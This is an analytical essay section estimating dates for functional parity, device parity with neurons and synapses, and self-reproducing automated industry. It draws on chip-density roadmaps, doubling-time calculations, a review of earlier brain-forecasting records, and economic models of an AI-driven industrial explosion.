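In a convincing demonstration, engineers would make a million artificial neurons without using living cells and pack them into 15 cubic millimetres, the space that a million neurons occupy on average in the human brain. The neurons would start unconnected, and each would have to form about 6,000 physical connections by following a rule of no more than a megabyte. The rule could not contain a full list of the connections, which would take about 15 gigabytes. The engineers would then remove a tenth of the block, supply new unconnected neurons and see whether the wiring recovered.

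A second team would print a block with the same number of neurons and connections and load it with copied weights. Both blocks would do the same tasks, and the comparison would include the cost of making each block and of finding the growth rule. If printing produced an equally dense block for the same price or less, machines would not need development to match the brain's wiring, though self-repair might still justify it in places without spare parts. If the grown block worked and nobody could print one like it affordably, Wilczek would be right that engineers have to learn to grow their machines. Success with a million neurons would make larger blocks plausible only if growth time rose much more slowly than the number of neurons, as it does in an embryo.

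## From the evidence to dates

When a device will be good enough depends on how far it has to improve and how quickly engineers improve it. For a silicon synapse as small as a real one, calculations using reasonable values for both give dates from 2036 to well into the next century.

### A gap and a doubling time

If a device improves by regular doublings, then

years = log₂(gap) × doubling time

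The gap is how many times better the device has to become, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Podobas's smallest silicon synapse that can learn covers about 600 times the area of a human synapse, so engineers would have to halve its area 9.2 times. At two years per halving, the usual version of Moore's law, this would take 18 years, until 2044. At three years per halving, it would take 28 years, until 2054. The synapse with the most elaborate learning rule covers at least 12,700 times the area of a human synapse, so it would need 13.6 halvings, or 27 to 41 years.

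The estimated date depends as much on the choice of measure as on the pace of halving. If its circuits are one micrometre thick, the simplest silicon synapse is only about thirty times too big by volume, a gap of 4.9 halvings, or 10 to 15 years. The starting date is also debatable. Podobas assumed a 7-nanometre process, which chip makers have used since about 2018, so some of the halvings have already happened.

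### The pace chip makers expect

From 1998 to 2010, the density of logic circuits rose by 50 per cent a year, according to Wccftech's *Sub-1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034*. At that rate, density doubles every 1.7 years. In the roadmap that imec published in 2026, it grows much more slowly.

How much logic fits on a chip depends largely on the spacing between transistors and on the height of the standard blocks from which designers assemble circuits. imec expects the spacing to be 45 nanometres in 2028 and 42 in about 2030. It then stays at 42 for several generations, which Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes as almost an admission that ordinary shrinking is running out. The blocks do get shorter. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* gives their height as 5.5 wiring tracks in the 2028 generation and 3 tracks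 once manufacturers stack transistors in pairs, a design called CFET. If the tracks stay equally far apart, density rises by a factor of

(45 ÷ 42) × (5.5 ÷ 3) = 1.96

or almost one doubling. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that CFET would not be ready for commercial use until 2036, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. One doubling would therefore take about eight years.

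| How much too big | Doublings | Years at 2 each | Years at 3 each | Years at 8 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times (simplest rule, by volume) | 4.9 | 10 | 15 | 39 |
| 600 times (simplest rule, by area) | 9.2 | 18 | 28 | 74 |
| 12,700 times (most elaborate rule, by area) | 13.6 | 27 | 41 | 109 |

Even the eight-year pace could be optimistic. Around the middle of 2026, imec expected CFET in about 2033, but roughly six months later its estimate had slipped by three years. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, has shown a test circuit of about 1,000 such transistors, but 快科技 found no company with a production schedule for them.

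A synapse that learns has to store its strength, and memory is shrinking more slowly than logic. The area of TSMC's SRAM cells has barely changed since 2020, and the process the company plans for 2028 would cut that area by nearly 20 per cent, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026). A cut of that size over eight years means that density doubles every 25 years. At that rate, a 600-fold gap would take 230 years to close.

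### When the formula does not apply

The formula assumes small, steady gains, but stacking could produce a large gain at once. CFET won't, because putting one transistor on top of another can at best halve the area, and Intel's experiments have shown reductions of 30 to 50 per cent. Flash memory takes stacking much further, and its 332 layers are worth 8.4 of the 9.2 doublings that the simplest synapse needs.

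Flash makers can drill through hundreds of layers at once because every layer has the same simple pattern. A learning circuit contains several kinds of parts with different connections, so nobody can make it that way yet, and a thick block of working circuits would also be hard to cool. If engineers solved both problems, they could close most of the gap in a few product generations, and nobody could have predicted that from the doubling times of past chips.

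Time-multiplexing could make the gap in area irrelevant today, because one fast circuit can update 600 synapses in turn. Memory then limits the machine, and a forecast based on circuit size does not account for that limit.

The most serious problem is that the formula treats one property at a time, while device parity requires all of them together. Each property could reach its target in some device without any device having them all. Improving one property can also use up the gains needed for another, so parity could come later than the latest of the separate dates. An engineer who doubles a chip's density can fit twice as many synapses on it or give each synapse a better learning rule, but can't use the same space for both. Going from Podobas's simplest rule to the most elaborate one uses up 4.4 doublings, or 9 to 13 years of progress at the faster rates.

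### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains why Moravec revised his forecasts several times. In 1974 he thought the brain did about 10^12 operations a second. He thought that linking a million of Intel's new one-chip computers might match that, and that an effort like the Apollo programme could do it in ten years. By the end of the 1970s he estimated twenty years, with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to 10^13 operations a second and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again to 10^14, but computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had thought, so he expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

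Moravec's last forecast has held up well. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* prices a current server with eight AI processors at about $275,000, for roughly 3 × 10^16 low-precision operations a second. That is about 1.1 × 10^14 operations a second per $1,000, so buyers were paying the price Moravec forecast several years before his date. The match is loose because a low-precision operation does less than one of the instructions Moravec counted, and getting that price means buying a whole server.

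The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of extrapolation, but his hardware forecast was much less accurate. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020. In 2026 it buys about 1/180 of that. He expected 200 times as much computing as Moravec did for the same money, and ten years sooner. He thought computing power per dollar was already doubling every year. He also wrote that transistors were shrinking fivefold in length and width every ten years. On imec's roadmap, the spacing between them falls by 13 per cent between 2028 and 2038.

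Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed, but his forecast about abilities has held up better. He expected people to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029, which may turn out to be roughly right given what AI models can already do. However, he expected engineers to get there by scanning the brain and copying its design, which they have not done.

People who forecast copies of the brain have a poor record. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that building a human brain was possible "in 10 years". At about the same time, Dharmendra Modha of IBM predicted that the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019. Sejnowski (2010) reported both forecasts in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. He thought brain-like devices would become possible "at some point" if Moore's law lasted long enough, but warned that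 the simulations might at best resemble a baby's brain or a psychotic one. His forecast has not failed, mainly because he gave no date. Markram's and Modha's forecasts did not come true. The Dresden machine that began operating in 2025, six years after Modha's deadline, can simulate about a seventeenth of the brain's neurons in real time.

According to Piore's *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain*, Modha was also confident that his chips could form a system on the scale of the human brain using only 100 times the brain's power, or about 2,000 watts. His team had already simulated 530 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer, but far more slowly than real time. Darwin Monkey uses about 2,000 watts today and has a thousandth as many synapses as that simulation. Closing the gap would take ten doublings, or 20 to 30 years at the faster rates. Modha was describing what the chips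 could do and set no deadline, so his claim hasn't failed, but nobody has come close to fulfilling it.

Pessimists about chips have sometimes been right. Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, reported that engineers working on an industry roadmap expected traditional shrinking to end by about 2024. They were a little early, but transistor spacing has nearly stopped shrinking, as they predicted.

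In 2025, Olin-Ammentorp extrapolated the trend in AI chips and found that a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation "over the next decade". It is too early to check this projection, but the formula gives a similar answer. Some chips already reach 3.5 trillion operations per joule, the lower figure for the brain, and reaching the higher figure, 35 trillion, would take 3.3 more doublings, or 7 to 10 years. He will probably be right, though he says that arithmetic is not the hardest part.

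The successful forecasts were about the price of arithmetic or what machines could do. That is a reason to trust dates for functional parity more than dates for device parity, though a handful of well-known forecasts is a small and probably atypical sample.

### AI that speeds up the research

These extrapolations use data from a period when people did the research. If AI does much of it, the doubling time could fall. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes what might happen when AI systems improve AI. At first, human researchers set the pace. As AI takes over more of their work, each generation takes less time than the last, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Eventually the time per generation reaches a minimum, and growth becomes exponential, at a fast but steady rate, until it reaches some final limit.

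For hardware, that minimum could be long, because each generation includes physical work. Suppose a generation takes three years, one for design and two for building and testing. An AI that designed chips instantly would cut this to two years. If each generation doubled density, closing a 600-fold gap would then take 18 years instead of 28. Closing it in five years would require a new generation every six or seven months, including factory work. The split between design and building is only illustrative, but under any split, faster thinking can't save more time than people now spend thinking.

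Some experiments are also slow by nature. Renaudineau and colleagues waited 90 days to test whether their memristors would hold their values that long. Engineers can speed up ageing by heating a device, but they have to check that heat causes the same failures as time. AI could help by choosing better experiments, running many at once and replacing some with simulations. It could also propose a device that no one has considered, which would help far more than developing each generation faster.

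Whether current AI can do this kind of research is unclear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Designing a better device involves both kinds of task. Software can check whether a circuit follows a learning rule and estimate its area, so AI should be good at shrinking Podobas's synapses, but the choice of which new material to spend a year testing in the laboratory is much harder to check.

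### Factories that build factories

Faster research could lead to better devices, and robots that build robots could make more of them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes the strongest case that this would happen quickly. He assumes no new technology except AI that can do all the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and he argues that such an AI could also operate robots.

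Factories today can't grow much faster than their supply of workers. If factories could also make the workers, the limit would be how fast machines, buildings and power stations could produce more of themselves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates this from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Von Neumann also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. In one version of Binder's calculation the rate is 0.788 a year, which gives a doubling time of

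0.693 ÷ 0.788 = 0.88 years

or about ten and a half months. His other assumptions give longer times.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | About a year |
| The same, with delays for construction | Well under two years |
| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories run no more than today | Just over two years |

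The changeover would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and not enough of the machines that make them. Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in another two.

Robots themselves would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaced work costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous use. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But a low price doesn't show that a robot can do a person's work, let alone build another robot. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models robots built in people's factories separately from robots built by other robots. Its data constrain only the output of people's factories,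 so the growth rate for robots building robots is an assumption.

Chips are the most obvious weak point. A commenter on Binder's series expects the most advanced chips to be the main obstacle, because the industry is very complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs and that makers can compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He concedes that he hasn't studied the question in detail and that his tables may obscure the problem by grouping chips with a larger industry. The problem seems to deserve more study, given that ASML spent thirty years working on one type of machine. Older kinds of chips would be easier to make in quantity, but robots that used them would be less capable or use more power.

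Even a rapid expansion of chip production would do little for device parity by itself. If output doubled every year for ten years, the world would have about 1,000 times as many chips, but each silicon synapse would still be 600 times too big, because Binder's calculation assumes production methods stay the same. Expansion would help functional parity more, since a machine that needs a warehouse of chips becomes affordable if chips are cheap enough.

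### Tasks that hold back the rest

By contrast, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect automation to speed up growth for at least 75 years, but slowly. They expect output to be only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. The effect is slow because most production needs many tasks, and the slowest ones limit total output.

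A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a product requires two equally important tasks, and

output = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task done. If both are 1, output is 1. If machines make *a* practically infinite, output rises only to 2. If all the workers who used to do the first task move to the second, *b* doubles and output reaches 4. It then stops growing until machines learn the second task or people get better at it.

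Binder accepts this logic but thinks the effect is only a delay. If people still have to do one task in twenty, he says, production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers, and by then someone will probably have automated the rest. Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on how automation has spread in the past, which may be a poor guide to an AI that can learn any job. They also estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT, which they call the weakest part of their work, and they say the numbers will change. The two forecasts differ mainly on how soon machines will do the last tasks, which neither method measures.

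*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) tries to estimate when those tasks could be automated, and its example shows how sensitive such dates are to the growth rate of computing. It assumes that automating physical work takes 10^30 operations a year and that the world starts with 10^22, growing at about 22 per cent a year. Physical work then becomes automatable after 92 years. If computing doubled every year instead, it would take 27 years.

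Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to set the pace. In medicine, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask whether simulation or better regulation could make trials faster. A new chip factory faces similar delays from permits, power lines and customers who want proof that its parts are reliable. Binder replies that adoption might take a few extra years, which matters little when nobody knows whether AI that can do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects that if one country banned an automated economy, another would build it.

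Binder makes a good case that materials and machines would not prevent fast growth, but a much weaker case that the growth will happen. After Forethought, a research group that studies these scenarios, interviewed him, one reader responded that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects a relatively gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

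### Three sets of dates

**Functional parity for nearly everything people do is estimated to arrive between about 2030 and 2050.** Machines have already reached it for many tasks. The range is Binder's for AI that can do people's cognitive work, and it assumes that developers keep improving vision, learning and robot control on ordinary chips. Slow adoption would not change the range, because a machine can be capable of a job before anyone uses it for that job.

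A robot that works alone on 20 watts may take longer. If it needs Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, its chips must do 50 trillion operations per joule, about 14 times the 3.5 trillion that some chips reach now. That is 3.8 doublings, which gives 2034 to 2038 if efficiency doubles every two or three years, and 2057 if it doubles every eight. These dates leave out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory, so they are more likely to be early than late.

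**Engineered devices might match neurons and synapses between about 2040 and 2100, if silicon can combine the required properties.** The early date assumes that volume is the right measure, that a simple learning rule is enough and that density doubles every three years. The late date uses area instead and assumes that density doubles every eight years. Both dates also assume that engineers solve the wiring problem, which trends in transistor size don't guarantee. A way to stack learning circuits as flash makers stack memory cells could bring the date into the 2030s, and AI might find one. If silicon can't combine the properties, these dates don't apply, and matching neurons and synapses will depend on a new kind of device. Wilczek's "decades, if not centuries" is still a reasonable guess for the parts, though not for intelligence.

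**High-closure self-reproduction by a whole automated industry might arrive between about 2035 and 2060.** This estimate adds five to ten years of construction to Binder's date range for the arrival of sufficiently capable AI. It assumes that robots can run mines, power stations and chip factories without people, and that governments allow it. If some physical tasks prove hard to automate, the date could be many decades later.

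A compact machine that reproduces itself is much harder to date. With capable robots, engineers might build something like NASA's 100-tonne factory in the 2040s if someone had a reason to pay for it, but that factory would import its chips. A machine that also made its own chips would have to contain a chip factory, and nobody knows how small one can be.
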